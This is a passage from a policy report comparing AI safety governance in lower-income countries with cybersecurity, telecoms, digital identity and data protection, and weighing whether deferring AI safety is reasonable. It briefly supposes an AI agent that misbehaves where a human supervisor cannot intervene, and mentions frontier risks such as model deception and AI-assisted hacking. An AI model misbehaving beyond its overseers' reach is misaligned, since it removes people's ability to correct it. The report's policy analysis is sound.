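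It is also still unclear who is in charge, despite more funding. The Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's cyber coordinator* argues that a foreign government offering help in a cyber emergency would still not know which Indonesian body to call.

The Philippines, then a lower-middle-income country, cut its cybersecurity budget from 600 million pesos for 2023 to 300 million for 2024, and the responsible secretary complained that the teams were shrinking, according to the Inquirer's *DICT laments 2024 budget cut*. Hackers had attacked the state health insurer a few weeks earlier. The government had already drafted the 2024 budget by then, so it was not responding to the attack, but years of warnings had evidently not prevented the cut.

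A crisis can therefore raise a field's priority, but permanent budgets may take a year or two to rise. It also helps if an organisation already exists to receive the money. Costa Rica had a tiny response team it could enlarge, and Indonesia had an agency with its own budget. If a faulty AI system caused a scandal in Ghana now, the Responsible AI Authority would not yet exist to receive emergency funds. The public might also be slow to notice the harm, because unfair loan refusals are much harder to see than a passport office that has stopped working.

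### Cybersecurity bodies across income groups

ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) scores 194 countries and territories on law, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and cooperation, then sorts them into five tiers. It is still the latest edition, and the next should appear in late 2027, according to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026).

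The most useful figure for comparison with AI is the share of countries with a national computer incident response team, which helps public bodies and companies deal with cyberattacks.

| Income group | Countries with a national response team |
|---|---|
| High | 89% |
| Upper-middle | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 67% |
| Low | 46% |

Two-thirds of lower-middle-income countries have found enough specialists to open a team, almost the same share as among upper-middle-income countries, and most did so without a national emergency like Costa Rica's. Nearly half of low-income countries also have a team, but the lower share suggests that a shortage of money or skills matters more there.

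The index records only whether a measure exists, partly exists or does not exist, so the figures do not measure how good the teams are. Countries score best on law and worst on technical measures and capacity development. Of the 132 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy, only 85 have one that covers critical infrastructure, consultation, an action plan and how to keep the strategy up to date. ITU also found that many countries in the middle and lower tiers lack staff, equipment and lasting funding.

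In 2024, Indonesia reached the top tier of the index and also lost access to a data centre that had almost no backups. Sirait and colleagues report that the government aims to score 98 on the index by 2029. This gives the cyber agency a clear target to show the finance ministry, but also a reason to add measures that raise the score even if they would not have prevented the 2024 failure.

### What capacity models miss

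Governments and donors also use the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, developed at the University of Oxford. Assessors hold workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, then judge how developed a country is in five areas:

- policy and strategy
- culture and society
- education and skills
- law and regulation
- standards, organisations and technologies

Within each area, they rate specific aspects on a five-stage scale: start-up, formative, established, strategic and dynamic. A country with no organised response to attacks would be at the first stage, and one that continually adapts its response to new threats would be at the last. Governments have used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and the results help donors decide where to spend money.

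In *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) argue that the model measures institutions but not whether protection reaches people at home. A country can score well on public awareness for running a national campaign, even if the campaign reached few people. Their main example is Jordan, a lower-middle-income country with a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy. A domestic worker in Amman may still not know that a camera in the living room sends video to her employer's phone, or who she could complain to.

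They describe four reasons protection may not reach a household. People may not know their rights, the person who controls a device may have power over the rest of the household, complaints may be hard to make, and safer technology may cost too much. To check this against the model's own results, they read fifteen published reports on countries ranging from The Gambia to Switzerland. Fourteen clearly described gaps in public awareness, and twelve described reporting channels that people rarely used or struggled to find. None examined who controlled a device within a household.

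The evidence is suggestive but limited. Most of the detailed fieldwork comes from Jordan, and Albayaydh did much of it. The fifteen reports were not a random sample, and an AI system did the first round of coding, which the authors then checked. They count nine reports with a clear affordability problem, but their country-by-country table shows only seven. The gap is also not unique to poor countries, since the British and Swiss reports show most of the same weaknesses.

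Albayaydh and Flechais accept that the model does what its designers intended, but they criticise donors and governments that treat a better score as proof of better protection. They warn that a higher score on newer AI governance indexes, such as the AGILE Index, doesn't prove better protection either. Opening an AI office would immediately raise a country's score, but a farmer whose loan was refused by software would benefit only if she knew about the office and could reach it.

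They suggest some inexpensive checks, such as asking residents to name one of their rights, or sending someone to file a complaint and counting the steps. An AI regulator could use the same checks, which would also make mimicry harder because a government cannot pass them just by publishing a law.

### How phone companies came to fund their regulators

Telecoms regulation spread quickly through poor countries. The world had about a dozen separate telecoms regulators in 1990 and more than 150 by 2010. Much of the pressure came from outside. The World Bank encouraged governments to open their state telephone monopolies to competition, and many countries accepted a 1997 World Trade Organization agreement that called for a regulator independent of the phone companies. Governments also had a strong incentive of their own, because regulated phone companies could bring in a great deal of money.

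Nigeria created the Nigerian Communications Commission in 1992, when it was a low-income country, but the commission achieved little for most of its first decade. In 2001 the country had only about half a million phone lines for more than 120 million people. That January the commission auctioned mobile licences, and two new operators, MTN and Econet, paid US$285 million each. About a dozen years later, Nigerians had more than 100 million active mobile lines.

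The commission has two main sources of income. It pays for its own work with licence fees and an annual levy on operators' revenue, and it passes the proceeds of selling spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones use, to the federal treasury, along with part of any surplus. In 2020 its head, Umar Danbatta, reported that it had passed roughly ₦345 billion, or about US$1 billion, to the treasury in five years. Because the commission brings in money for the government, a finance minister has little reason to underfund it.

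A small levy on phone companies can raise a lot because their turnover is large. Kenya charges its bigger operators an annual fee of 0.4% of turnover. A company with a turnover of KSh 200 billion, roughly the size of Safaricom without its mobile money business, would pay KSh 800 million a year. That is more than five times the estimated KSh 144 million cost of a twelve-person AI safety unit.

Licences also give a regulator power over a company. In 2015 the Nigerian commission fined MTN US$5.2 billion for failing to disconnect millions of unregistered SIM cards. MTN settled for ₦330 billion, then worth about US$1.7 billion, and finished paying in 2019. Nigeria's regulators have had far less success collecting money from Meta. MTN would have lost its masts, shops and licence by leaving Nigeria, while Meta can run its services from abroad.

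Governments can charge companies for spectrum because the state owns the airwaves and only a few companies can use each band. AI safety has no equivalent, because an AI company can sell subscriptions in Lagos without using anything scarce that the Nigerian government controls. A government could still charge banks or phone companies that use AI, but this would add a cost to existing services, whereas mobile licences gave companies the right to enter a very profitable market.

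Funding from industry does not make a regulator independent of the government. In June 2021 the Nigerian commission instructed phone companies to block Twitter after the platform deleted a post by the president, and the block lasted seven months.

### Identity systems and late safeguards

Digital identity systems give each person a number or card that banks, phone companies and government offices can check electronically. They need secure databases, fingerprint scanners and registration centres in remote districts, so they are at least as demanding as a small AI office. Many poor governments have built them anyway, often with loans from development banks.

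Bangladesh was a low-income country in 2007 and 2008, when its election commission and army registered about 80 million voters with photographs and fingerprints. The World Bank lent US$195 million in 2011 to turn this register into a national identity system with smart cards. The election commission already had the data and local offices, and people soon needed the cards to open a bank account or buy a SIM card.

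Bangladesh had no general data protection law in 2023, when a government website for registering births and deaths exposed the personal data of more than 50 million people, including national identity numbers. The government issued such a law by ordinance in November 2025, fourteen years after the World Bank loan.

In 2020, the World Bank, France's development agency and the European Investment Bank put together US$430 million for the identity system in Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country, and tied part of the money to a data protection law. Nigeria passed the law in June 2023, so the condition probably helped. But by then the system had registered about 100 million people. The government had also used it in April 2022 to block outgoing calls from more than 70 million phone lines not linked to an identity number.

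Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, gained its safeguards through the courts. The government registered more than 35 million people for an identity scheme called Huduma Namba in spring 2019, several months before the country had a data protection law. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that the scheme could continue only with a proper legal framework. In October 2021 the court found the rollout of the scheme's cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data.

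All three countries carried out mass registration before passing a general data protection law. This is some of the best evidence that priorities matter as well as capacity, because the same governments were responsible for both the service and the safeguards. A state that could take the fingerprints of 80 million people could have drafted a data protection law sooner, but registration, like a fibre network, gave ministers and lenders a result they could count.

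### Five points of comparison

The table compares these fields with data protection and AI safety in lower-income countries. The ratings are judgements based on the cases, and individual countries will differ.

| | Own revenue | Visible harm | Outside pressure | Existing institution to build on | Measurable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | High: licences, levies, spectrum | Medium: no phone service | High: lenders and trade rules | Medium: a ministry and a state phone company | High: lines, coverage, prices |
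| Digital identity | Low to medium: fees for checks | Medium: people shut out of services | High: development-bank loans | High: election bodies and civil registries | High: people registered |
| Cybersecurity | Low | High once services stop | Medium: donors and indexes | Medium: ICT ministries and security agencies | Medium: teams and incidents |
| Data protection | Medium: registration fees | Medium: exposed or misused data | High: access to trade | Low to medium | Medium: decisions and fines |
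| AI safety | Low | Mixed: clear for deepfakes, hidden for unfair decisions, mostly in the future for frontier risks | Low: summits and voluntary principles | Medium: data, telecoms and cyber bodies | Low: few agreed measures |

AI safety is the only field without a high rating in any column. Its best prospect is probably to work through existing institutions, many of which lower-income countries have only because they built up the other fields first.

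A general lack of state capacity cannot fully explain AI safety's low rank. Chowdhury and Das, who think it does, cite the AGILE Index, which found a gap of more than 40 percentage points between high- and middle-income countries in carrying out AI regulation. The gap may well be real, but it does not show that middle-income countries cannot build regulators. Nigeria built a telecoms regulator that collected more than a billion dollars from one company, and two-thirds of lower-middle-income countries have a cyber response team.

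The explanation is more convincing when limited to AI safety testing, which has fewer settled methods and scarcer specialists than telecoms or cybersecurity. Telecoms regulators could learn from decades of engineering practice, and a cyber response team can use standard tools and international training. The difference could explain why Kenya has no laboratory for advanced models, but not why a ministry has no list of the AI systems it uses.

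Most governments found some money for cybersecurity, even though it has hardly any income of its own. Fee income seems to affect how large and financially secure a regulator becomes more than whether a government creates one.

Visible harm also only partly explains why governments invest in these fields. It brought money for cybersecurity in Costa Rica and Indonesia, but governments did not need a disaster to set up telecoms regulators or identity systems. They wanted phone networks, licence income and a register of their citizens.

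Outside pressure fits the comparison better. Lenders, trade partners or donors backed all four other fields, and mostly offered something specific in return, such as a loan or market access. AI safety has had plenty of declarations but very few such exchanges. The Nigerian identity loan suggests that a loan condition can get even a safeguard adopted, though perhaps too late to shape the system it is supposed to protect.

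The government's own interests matter at least as much. Telecoms brought in revenue, and digital identity gave officials a popular service and more control over the population. An AI safety office would offer none of these, and it might stop ministers from using a system they wanted. This could explain why governments have been quicker to register people than to protect their data, and why AI strategies lead to training courses sooner than to the hiring of inspectors.

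These four fields make the case look stronger than it is, because many governments did build something in each of them. A fairer test would include areas that poor countries have neglected, such as the safety of industrial chemicals, and check whether those areas also lack revenue, outside pressure and countable results.

AI safety may also be a low priority because it is new. Nigeria's telecoms commission was relatively obscure for just over eight years before its first big auction, and most of the AI bodies that lower-income governments have proposed are less than three years old. But the commission gained prominence when the government began to sell mobile licences, and no similar event is in sight for AI safety.

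## Whether putting AI safety later is a reasonable choice

Governments that rank AI safety low are partly making a choice, and it may be a good one. A health minister who delays an AI regulator to pay for vaccines, for example, has a sensible reason. Whether waiting is a good choice depends mostly on how much harm AI causes in the meantime and how much of it the government can repair later.

### The case for waiting

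Other spending saves lives more reliably than AI safety spending does. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly US$5,000. A twelve-person AI safety unit in Kenya would cost about US$1.1 million a year, enough to save about 220 people through those programmes, and nobody can show that the unit would save 20. Health services also have more basic needs. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization's threshold for universal health coverage is 4.45.

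A small state also has little influence over frontier models. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes, told the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. She added that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. These figures come from the United Nations' *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*, an automatic transcript of the session.

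Such a state can still benefit from safety work that others pay for. If Britain's AI Security Institute finds a dangerous flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, users in Malawi get the fixed model too. Ireri and colleagues want more testing in Africa, but part of their analysis supports this argument. They concluded that a model would not come to pursue the wrong goal in a distinctively African way, because developers everywhere use the same training methods and model designs. A general fix found in California should therefore also work in Lagos, although local languages and conditions may expose failures that the developer missed.

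Early rules may also fit the technology badly. The EU has already had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. At the Geneva meeting, the head of an AI software company described how the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to other software, went from announcement to near-universal use in about 18 months. A detailed law drafted just before the announcement could have been out of date before parliament passed it.

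Most of these arguments concern frontier models and detailed AI laws. They give a welfare ministry little reason to delay checking its own software, because no foreign institute will check it for the ministry. Only the argument about cost also applies to these checks.

### Whether safety is a "luxury good"

Iluobe and Selvan found that African AI strategies emphasise development more consistently than safety. They discuss the view that AI safety is "something of a luxury good", which is economists' term for something that takes up a larger share of people's spending as they grow richer. On this view, governments will turn to AI safety once they have met more basic needs.

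Iluobe and Selvan think this has some merit but raise two objections. One is that the most important AI risks for Africa are already present. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are happening, and dependence on foreign technology is building up. They are right that this makes AI safety unlike a purchase that a family can put off. But a present harm can still be much smaller than the harm from malaria, so the objection also needs evidence of how large the harms are.

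Their other objection is that politics helps determine how far safety and opportunity conflict. Large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities, so a low ranking for safety may partly reflect what those companies want. This is a good reason not to treat a government's ranking as proof of what its citizens need, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, since most finance ministers would put electricity ahead of AI safety even without the companies' influence.

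Iluobe and Selvan also accept that no country can deal alone with concentrated power or loss of human oversight. For these risks, they mainly want African governments to join the international talks while the rules are still being written, which is a much smaller request than setting up a national testing laboratory.

### Documented harms

There is real evidence of harm from AI in lower-income countries, but misuse and system errors are better documented than the extent of the damage they caused.

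| Case | What the record shows | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2022 election | Altered audio and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions | Weak on AI's role and on the effect |
| Ghana, 2024 election | People tried to use generative AI to influence the presidential vote | Good for the attempt, none for the effect |
| Kenya, 2025–26 | One person used an AI model to mass-produce political content | Good for the activity, none for the effect |
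| Telangana, India, from 2014 | The state wrongly cancelled food-subsidy cards | Strong on the errors, less clear on the software's share |
| Uganda, 2020 protests | Police used facial-recognition cameras to find suspects | Strong on the use, weak on wrongful arrests |
| Medical translation | Software turned antibiotics into insecticides | Good for the error, no recorded injury |

Iluobe and Selvan take the first two cases from *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), a report for the Global Center on AI Governance. Kenya voted in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, and people can alter an audio clip with ordinary editing software. The Ghanaian case comes from OpenAI's reports on misuse. OpenAI can see what its users generated but not whether it changed any voter's mind.

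Capital FM reports the more recent Kenyan case, in which Anthropic removed the account responsible. Researchers at Trust Lab also identified 17 major coordinated disinformation campaigns in Kenya in 2025, but it is unclear from that number how many used AI. These findings are a reasonable cause for concern before the 2027 election, though they do not show that AI has changed an election result.

The best evidence of harm to large numbers of people comes from the state of Telangana in India, a lower-middle-income country. Between 2014 and 2019, the state cancelled about 1.9 million food-subsidy cards, partly by using software that matches people across government databases. After the Supreme Court ordered a recheck in 2022, officials found that more than 15,000 of the first 206,000 or so applications they reviewed (about 7.5%) came from eligible households, some of which had gone without subsidised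 food for years.

Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, told the Geneva meeting about AI-generated clones of public figures, faked scenes from war zones and sexual images of women and girls. He said detection tools work worst for the people most at risk, particularly outside rich countries. WITNESS works directly with journalists and activists who encounter these fakes, so its evidence is first-hand, but that evidence does not measure how common the fakes are.

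There are probably more harms than those recorded. A country without a complaints desk or incident register will produce few records, and its government may then cite the lack of records as a reason not to set one up. But the problem could also be small, so the lack of records is a better argument for collecting evidence than for creating a large regulator.

### What a government can undo later

Deferring AI safety is much less risky if a government can correct its mistakes later. Iluobe and Selvan argue that it often can't, because contracts, infrastructure and working habits become hard to change once established. In January 2026, for example, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a US$50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If a serious fault appears after nurses have come to rely on such a tool, the health ministry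 may have to choose between keeping the faulty tool and having none.

*Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska, 2026) reports that local agencies relied on existing laws to close Worldcoin's iris-scanning project in Kenya. This gives some support to the case for putting AI safety later. But if someone had stolen the scans before the company deleted them, the people scanned would have had no remedy, because they could not replace their irises.

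Software is often easier to repair. The same executive who praised the Model Context Protocol admitted that its designers had not included proper controls over what an AI system could do without permission. They added these later, at some cost. A government can therefore reasonably wait longer to address safety with a chatbot it can switch off than with a biometric database or a ten-year contract.

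### A hypothetical: a safety unit or an internet connection

Suppose a government has US$1.1 million to spend this year on either a small AI safety unit or connecting people to the internet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that a third of humanity is still offline, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

If it costs US$110 to connect one person, the money connects 10,000 people. If each of them gains US$60 a year for five years, perhaps from better crop prices and cheaper money transfers, the total benefit is US$3 million.

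The safety unit would check a new system that decides which of two million households receive a welfare payment. Suppose a faulty system would wrongly reject 2% of them, or 40,000 households. Each would lose US$150 a year, for a total of US$6 million a year. The table shows the harm the unit would avert on average, depending on how likely it is to prevent such a fault and how long the fault would otherwise last.

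| Chance that the unit prevents the fault | Fault would last 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | US$0.3 million | US$0.9 million | US$1.5 million |
| 10% | US$0.6 million | US$1.8 million | US$3.0 million |
| 25% | US$1.5 million | US$4.5 million | US$7.5 million |
| 50% | US$3.0 million | US$9.0 million | US$15.0 million |

If journalists or courts would expose the fault within a year, connectivity is the better choice unless the unit has a better than even chance of preventing the fault. If the fault would last five years, the unit needs only a chance of more than 10%. Telangana's recheck began about three years after the last cancellations in that period, and for a fault lasting three years the unit would need a chance of about one in six.

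The unit can get a fault fixed only if the system has one and the unit both finds it and persuades the ministry to fix it. If there is a 50% chance that the system is faulty, and a 50% chance that the unit would find the fault and get it fixed, the overall chance is 25%. But if ministers ignore the unit, the chance falls to almost zero, and the government should buy the internet connections.

The country as a whole arguably loses less than US$6 million a year, because the government keeps the money it wrongly withholds. But US$150 matters far more to a family that depends on welfare than to the treasury. The first adjustment lowers the estimated loss and the second raises it, and a careful study would include both.

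Including a possible catastrophe changes the calculation. Ireri and colleagues count an economic loss as severe if it reaches 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). For Kenya, with a GDP of about US$130 billion, that would be US$6.5 billion. A safety unit would match the US$3 million benefit of connectivity if it reduced the chance of such a loss by about one in 2,200. Nobody knows whether a dozen officials could do that. The same reasoning would also justify flood defences, disease surveillance and many other precautions, so it is a poor basis for choosing between them.

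### Whose risks count

The case for deferral also depends on what "AI safety" means. Orembo accepts that frontier risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, are legitimate, but argues that the international agenda mostly measures these and misses deployment risks. If safety means only frontier risks, a poor government can easily conclude that safety work is someone else's responsibility.

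Orembo adds that voluntary safety measures, like borrowed laws, depend on institutions that many countries lack. A company's admission that its system performs badly in some languages may lead to a lawsuit or a ban in a country with an active press and working courts, but may have no effect elsewhere.

The Geneva meeting brought together more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegates from lower-income countries did not ask to postpone safety. Pakistan's delegate argued that a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess, and that the ability to evaluate AI is part of safety. Ethiopia's delegate said unequal access to technical expertise keeps developing countries from participating fully. Bangladesh's delegate wanted binding legal obligations, but also rules that would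 not burden start-ups.

The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) used almost the same words. The Group of 77 endorsed human oversight and accountability but said countries would need practical support to provide them. A government can use this position to seek help setting up a real regulator, or to delay setting one up until someone else funds it.

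According to eTrade for all, Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. Some people had difficulty even attending the event. A researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology could not get a visa in time, so a colleague gave her talk on AI incident reporting.

The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, an annual scientific review, told delegates that laboratory studies and real incidents now support concerns about frontier risks and that governments cannot put off addressing them indefinitely. Bangladesh's delegate also mentioned cyber threats and attacks that corrupt a model's training data, so rich countries are not the only ones worried about technical weaknesses.

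Orembo's criticism fits the AI safety institutes better than it fits the UN. The United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Frontier risks are not among them. The UN process may therefore have the opposite weakness, since 163 delegations can more easily agree about development than about what to do with a model that can break into banks' computer systems.

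*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism about race. It found no attempts to address anti-Blackness or racial harm in the AI safety research it examined, and concluded that the field does not intend to protect everyone. This is good evidence of a gap in that research but weaker evidence of intent, because other researchers have studied racial harm for years under the label of algorithmic bias. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, told the Geneva meeting that people from the global majority often make up less than 5% of a test dataset.

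### Safety evaluations designed elsewhere

Ireri and colleagues try to bring the two agendas together by asking how a frontier model could cause a disaster in African conditions. They argue that developers usually test a model's answers in isolation, or in settings with steady electricity, good internet connections and enough trained staff. Results from such tests may not hold elsewhere, a problem they call the portability gap. For example, a company might rely on a human supervisor to stop an AI agent that misbehaves, but the supervisor cannot intervene if the internet connection has failed.

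They analyse each risk in terms of a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure. The campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s illustrates the difference. The hazard was the same everywhere, but many African countries had weak health services (the vulnerability) and large affected populations (the exposure). The organisers used much the same strategy in every region, and it failed in Africa after succeeding in many other regions.

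Ireri and colleagues also propose a lower threshold for disaster. Leading AI companies define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of US$200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's. Ireri and colleagues therefore count a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost 5% of a country's GDP, which is about US$40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, a lower-middle-income country. They include only sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI.

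This definition excludes most of the harms that worry Orembo. Credit-scoring software that gradually shuts informal workers out of finance would not count, however many people it affected, and neither would a thousand deaths spread over a decade. Ireri and colleagues leave these harms out because different methods are needed for them, not because they think the harms unimportant. Still, a government that adopted only this definition would overlook much of what already harms its citizens.

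The study by Ireri and colleagues is a conceptual argument with no experiment. They did not compare a model's results in African settings with its results elsewhere, so Iluobe and Selvan's claim that the study shows that evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings is too strong. The argument rests on research in related fields, such as medical AI that performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data. That research makes the portability gap likely, but the study does not measure how large it is.

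### Hacking across borders

AI-assisted hacking is the clearest frontier risk for countries that build no models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

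Banks in Dhaka often run the same software as banks in London, and criminals can attack either from anywhere. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) predicts that advanced AI will do disproportionate harm in Africa. This is plausible where few people can restore a broken system, but it is a forecast. Some places may be less exposed, such as clinics that keep their records on paper, which cannot be hacked remotely.

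Relying on other countries' safety work helps up to a point. Many Glasswing partners maintain software used around the world, so their repairs can protect a ministry that has never heard of the programme, provided it installs the updates. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to update is at greater risk.

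Most of this work is ordinary cybersecurity. A lower-income country can reasonably let others test AI models that can hack, but it has to update its own tax authority's servers. Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice president, has acknowledged how difficult it is to prepare developing countries for AI threats. Kim called for close work with richer countries and companies, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

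### Which lower-income governments had access to Mythos

India is the only lower-income country with reported access to Mythos Preview. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of the countries from press reports: India and 13 high-income countries. The list is incomplete, so another lower-income country may have had access without a public record.

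Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that government agencies were among the Indian recipients. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* also reports that both government and private organisations received it, but that their identities are secret. KNN India reports fewer than ten Indian participants, with public organisations among them, but describes government bodies, possibly including the national cyber response team CERT-In, as still expecting access. Some Indian public bodies therefore very probably had the model in June, though it is unclear which.

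India had advantages that few lower-income countries share, and countries such as Nepal or Malawi could not easily match its response. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that the Indian government discussed access to Mythos with the United States as part of wider bilateral talks. India also has large software companies. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reports that two of them, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, were already testing their products against the threat in May, and that Infosys was repairing its widely used banking software.

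Some Indians doubted that access was worth pursuing. Prakash (2026) argued in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* that India might be safer if it put more resources into open-source software. The two approaches are compatible, and open-source repairs would also help countries that Anthropic had not invited.

Access can also disappear quickly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it revoked the order on 30 June (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The Wire reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that when the government began to relax the order, Mythos 5 went first to selected American organisations.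 The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so India may have kept its access throughout. But a government that plans to defend its banks with a foreign model now has to plan for losing access without warning.

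## Ways for a small administration to govern AI

A government with a dozen AI specialists cannot do everything that AI safety governance involves, but Chowdhury and Das argue that it should not wait to act. They say that AI is already doing harm, and that an unenforceable law misleads citizens and investors about how well protected they are. A small administration can attempt less or use work that other institutions have already done.

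### One regulator and a few sectors

Chowdhury and Das want governments to prioritise databases that can exchange information, one well-funded regulator with real authority, and training for civil servants before their agencies start using AI, and to focus on two or three sectors.

Focusing on a few sectors would probably save the most work. A regulator that covered only bank lending and welfare payments would deal with a few dozen lenders and perhaps one ministry. Its staff would see the same faults repeatedly and could reuse their tests. But nobody would be watching AI in schools or police stations, and ministers might leave out the sectors in which the government itself uses AI. Publishing the criteria for choosing sectors, such as how many people a system affects and how hard its mistakes are to reverse, would make such omissions harder. By those criteria, the software that Telangana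 used to cancel food-subsidy cards would rank well above a tourism chatbot.

A single regulator would avoid spreading specialists over too many bodies. It would still need legal powers and a budget, which most of the proposed AI offices lack, so this part of the plan depends on a decision by the finance ministry.

Connecting government databases would help a regulator trace how a ministry reached a decision, but it is likely to be the slowest and most expensive of the four steps. It can also do harm, since Telangana's errors came partly from software that matched people across databases. Each ministry could start more cheaply by logging which system contributed to a decision and what data it used.

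Chowdhury and Das offer limited evidence for the package as a whole. They praise Rwanda for concentrating on particular problems, such as access to health care and farm productivity, but those are priorities for using AI, which a country could have without regulating it. They rely more on their years as civil servants. Their case is also consistent with *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2025), which found that many African governments develop AI policies without considering whether they can implement them.

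### Existing regulators and public contracts

Central banks, health regulators and consumer agencies can act on AI without waiting for a new office because, as CIPIT points out, the laws they enforce already apply to it. Cenfri proposes giving these regulators more data protection work, because financial regulators in particular often have long experience of balancing innovation against consumer protection. The data protection authority would keep general oversight, while sector regulators would write and enforce the detailed rules.

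South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, has partly done this. Its Information Regulator has issued codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaus that the industries' associations drafted. This saves the regulator a lot of drafting, but it also gives the companies the first say, so the regulator needs someone who knows enough to reject a bad clause.

Mozambique, a low-income country, is planning sandboxes (supervised trials) for new AI systems, according to The Independent's *Mozambique moves to govern AI as more African states build laws* (2026). The governor of its central bank said in June that banks and payment companies already use AI to detect fraud and deal with customers. A sandbox lets officials learn about a technology before they write rules for it. But each trial takes staff time, and a sandbox for new products does not cover the systems banks already use.

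No sector regulator is clearly responsible for harms such as those caused by general-purpose chatbots or deepfakes, so the government has to name an office to handle them.

Coordination can also end up serving goals other than oversight. Namibia, which the World Bank moved down to lower-middle-income in 2025, opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute in September 2026 to link the country's existing bodies. According to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*, the institute's four centres cover datasets, research, software development and innovation. None is for oversight, and the government has not published a budget or staff numbers.

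Public contracts let a government impose safety conditions even before it has an AI law. A smaller government could adapt a rule from Canada, a high-income country. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it for administrative decisions. A department that licenses proprietary software for such a system must preserve the government's right to access and test the software for an audit or investigation, and to let outside experts do the same. The directive exempts national security systems.

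A lower-income government could copy the access clause alone, since it costs little until somebody uses it. It could also require suppliers to report serious faults, give notice before changing the underlying model, and return the ministry's records when the contract ends. The ministry should also keep its own logs, because US privacy law stops American companies from giving foreign authorities users' messages and stored files unless the two governments have a suitable agreement (Dias, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI).

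A contract condition may also provoke fewer trade threats than the EU-style duties Dias warns about, because it binds only companies that choose to sell to the state.

A small ministry may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, but buyers have more power when they act together. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses, or "prequalifies", medicines and diagnostic tests. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that UNICEF, the Global Fund and other large buyers, which together spend billions of dollars a year, use these assessments when deciding what to buy. Donors who pay for AI tools in clinics could similarly insist on independent tests in local conditions.

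Contract conditions do not cover private lenders or the free chatbots that officials use on their phones. They can also fail inside the government, because a ministry that has promised results from a new system has little reason to look for its faults. The regulator or the state auditor, as well as the ministry that signed the contract, should therefore have the right to test the system.

### Sharing work across borders

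The eight members of the East African Community (EAC), all lower-income, have agreed on much joint AI work but carried out little of it so far. At a conference in Kigali that ended on 1 April 2026, they adopted 15 resolutions, according to Eye Radio's *East Africa agrees on 15 resolutions to advance AI* (2026). South Sudan's ICT minister, Ateny Wek Ateny, said the discussions would be meaningless without concrete action.

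| EAC plan | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Declaration on AI | Ministers adopted it in Kigali |
| AI strategy for 2026–2031 | Validated, but the draft was still before ministers |
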